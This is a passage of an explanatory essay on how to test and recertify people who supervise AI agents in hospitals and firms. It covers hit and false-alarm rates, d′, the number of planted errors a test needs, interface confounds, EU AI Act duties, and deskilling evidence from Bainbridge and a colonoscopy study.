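Her colleague's *d′* is also about 1.8, so the two doctors are equally good at telling wrong letters from correct ones and differ only in how readily they flag. Telling them to flag more or less often might make their results more alike, but raising *d′* would take better knowledge, a better screen or more time. The measure depends on the two curves having the same shape and spread, which may not be true of real letters, so an employer should report the two rates alongside it.

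At work, the agent makes a serious error in 5 per cent of its letters, or 50 in every 1,000. If the doctor performs as she did in the test, she catches 35 of these errors, misses 15 and raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 correct letters. Only about a quarter of the letters she flags contain a serious error. The table shows how these numbers change if her threshold moves while *d′* stays at 1.8.

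| Threshold for flagging | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86% | 24% | 43 | 7 | About 225 |
| As in the test | 70% | 10% | 35 | 15 | 95 |
| High | 50% | 3.6% | 25 | 25 | About 34 |

The case in the bottom row is a real possibility. A quarter of the letters in the test were wrong, compared with one in twenty at work, and she may be slower to flag errors when they are rarer.

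### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the hospital requires supervisors to catch at least 70 per cent of serious errors. The doctor caught exactly 70 per cent in the test, but it included only 20 wrong letters, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for her hit rate runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. She will miss 26 of the 50 errors in 1,000 letters if her true rate is at the bottom of that range, and seven or eight if it is at the top. The interval for *d′*, roughly 1.1 to 2.5, is just as wide in practice.

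Catching 14 of the 20 errors in a test isn't enough to show that a doctor meets a 70 per cent standard. If the hospital passed everyone who caught 14, a doctor who really catches 60 per cent of errors would pass a quarter of the time, and one who really catches 80 per cent would fail about 9 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she meets the standard, the doctor would have to catch 19 of the 20, since 18 falls just short. In a test with about 80 errors, catching 65 would be enough.

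A test with only twenty errors can still identify someone who shouldn't supervise. If a doctor catches only six, the confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 15 to 52 per cent, so her true rate is very probably below 70 per cent. A hospital could use a short test to exclude doctors who score this low, then let the others begin under closer supervision while it gathers more results by planting errors in their live work.

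The standard should depend on how many errors the agent makes. If the hospital can tolerate at most ten missed errors in 1,000 letters, and the agent makes 50, supervisors must catch at least 80 per cent. If an improved agent makes only 20, catching half is enough, though the test won't necessarily be easier to pass, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If the hospital also sets a limit for missed tenfold overdoses, it will need a separate set of planted errors to test whether supervisors can meet it.

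### Objections to testing

A supervisor's score depends heavily on which errors the examiner picks. The programmers usually fixed the refund error but almost never the class times error, so most of them would have passed a test made up of errors like the first. The examiner can reduce this problem by using several kinds of error, preferably ones the agent has made, and by limiting a pass to the kinds of work tested. A doctor who passes on blood results would then need another test before supervising referrals. But using several kinds of error makes the problem of small numbers worse. If a test has 20 errors, four of each of five kinds, a doctor who catches all four of one kind could still have a true hit rate of about 50 per cent for that kind. Small organisations will probably have to pool results across several supervisors to learn which kinds of error people tend to miss.

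People also try harder when they know they are being tested, so an exam score is closer to a supervisor's best performance than to her usual one. The examiner can make the test more realistic by placing some of the errors late in a long session, since approval fatigue takes time to develop. Planting errors in live work is even better. The supervisor should know that this happens but not when. This may make her more careful, which is a benefit as long as the practice continues. She also needs a firm rule to treat every error as real until the software identifies it as planted, because otherwise she may one day mistake a real overdose for a test.

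A test can also become outdated when an update changes the kinds of error the agent makes. Examiners can replace old items with recent failures, but they can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has already noticed. If a new version makes a subtle mistake that every supervisor overlooks, the test won't include it, so somebody with more time or expertise should occasionally check a random sample of approved work from scratch.

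The most serious objection is that people may use a good score to excuse a bad interface. Suppose the agent's screen hides a patient's earlier results behind three clicks, and one unusually diligent doctor finds most of the errors anyway. The vendor could cite her score as proof that people can oversee its product. If an ordinary doctor then misses an error, the hospital may blame the second doctor. Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on the person's ability, how detectable the errors are, and whether the available interventions work. A person's test score combines the effects of all three.

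The solution is to test the person and the interface together, varying one at a time. Langer and colleagues suggest evaluating oversight by comparing different designs. The hospital could have 12 doctors each review 40 letters on the current screen and another 40 on a new screen that shows earlier results beside the latest ones. Half the doctors would get the first set of letters on the current screen and half on the new one, so that an easier set would not favour either screen. If the same doctors catch 60 per cent of errors on the current screen and 80 per cent on the new one, the current screen was causing many of the misses. If one doctor catches 40 per cent on both, she probably needs more training or different work. If nearly everyone misses the same error on both screens, the hospital should have software check for it or take that task away from the agent.

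A joint test also fits the way the AI Act divides responsibility. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must supply a competent person. Testing several people on more than one screen gives useful evidence about both, but it doesn't measure the supervisor's authority, which Article 26 also requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes authority to mean that a supervisor can overrule a system without harming her career, even when her employer also measures how quickly she works. A doctor who catches every planted error in a test may let real ones through at work if each correction puts her further behind her target.

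### Why a pass should expire

A pass is evidence about one person using one version of an agent, through one interface, on certain kinds of work. The agent's developer may change the model or the interface within months. The person can change too, partly because of the agent.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator who only monitors a machine may gradually become an inexperienced one, because people keep a skill by using it. Yet the operator still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation did. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors will never have done. A senior litigator can judge a motion drafted by an agent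 because she has written hundreds herself, but a lawyer who joins the firm this year may write very few.

A user of coding agents told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Little evidence goes beyond people's impressions. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In one 685-patient trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

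Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors performed without such a system after they had become used to it. They compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they performed afterwards with the AI switched off. The fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

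The researchers suspect that the fall occurred because the doctors had come to depend on the AI and had become less attentive without it. Critics, including Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, replied that a heavier workload might explain it. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill, although their habits of attention could change faster. No comparable centre continued without AI over the same months, so the study can't rule out other changes between the two periods. Sánchez treats such evidence as a reason to investigate rather than a demonstrated effect.

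If the fall was real, a test from before the AI arrived would have overstated how well these doctors worked without it three months later, whatever caused the fall. A supervisor needs that unaided skill to catch what the agent misses, even if the two find more together than she would alone. Her retest should include some cases that she works through without seeing the agent's answer. Bainbridge recommended giving operators regular hands-on work, or practice on a simulator where this was impossible. The litigator could write one motion in ten herself, and the doctor could handle one morning's results a week without the agent.

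Velasco and colleagues recommend reassessing people who oversee high-risk systems at least once a year and whenever the system changes. The one-year interval is a judgment, since nobody has measured how quickly a professional's ability to supervise an agent fades. Reassessment should happen sooner after a major update, a redesigned screen, a new kind of task or a long absence.

A pass should expire on a fixed date, so that supervisors have to show they are still competent even if nobody has proved that they have got worse. A decline is hard to prove. If the doctor catches 14 of 20 errors this year and 11 next year, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in her hit rate from 70 to 55 per cent, the hospital would need about 160 planted errors in each test. By the time it had gathered that many, she might have been supervising badly for months.
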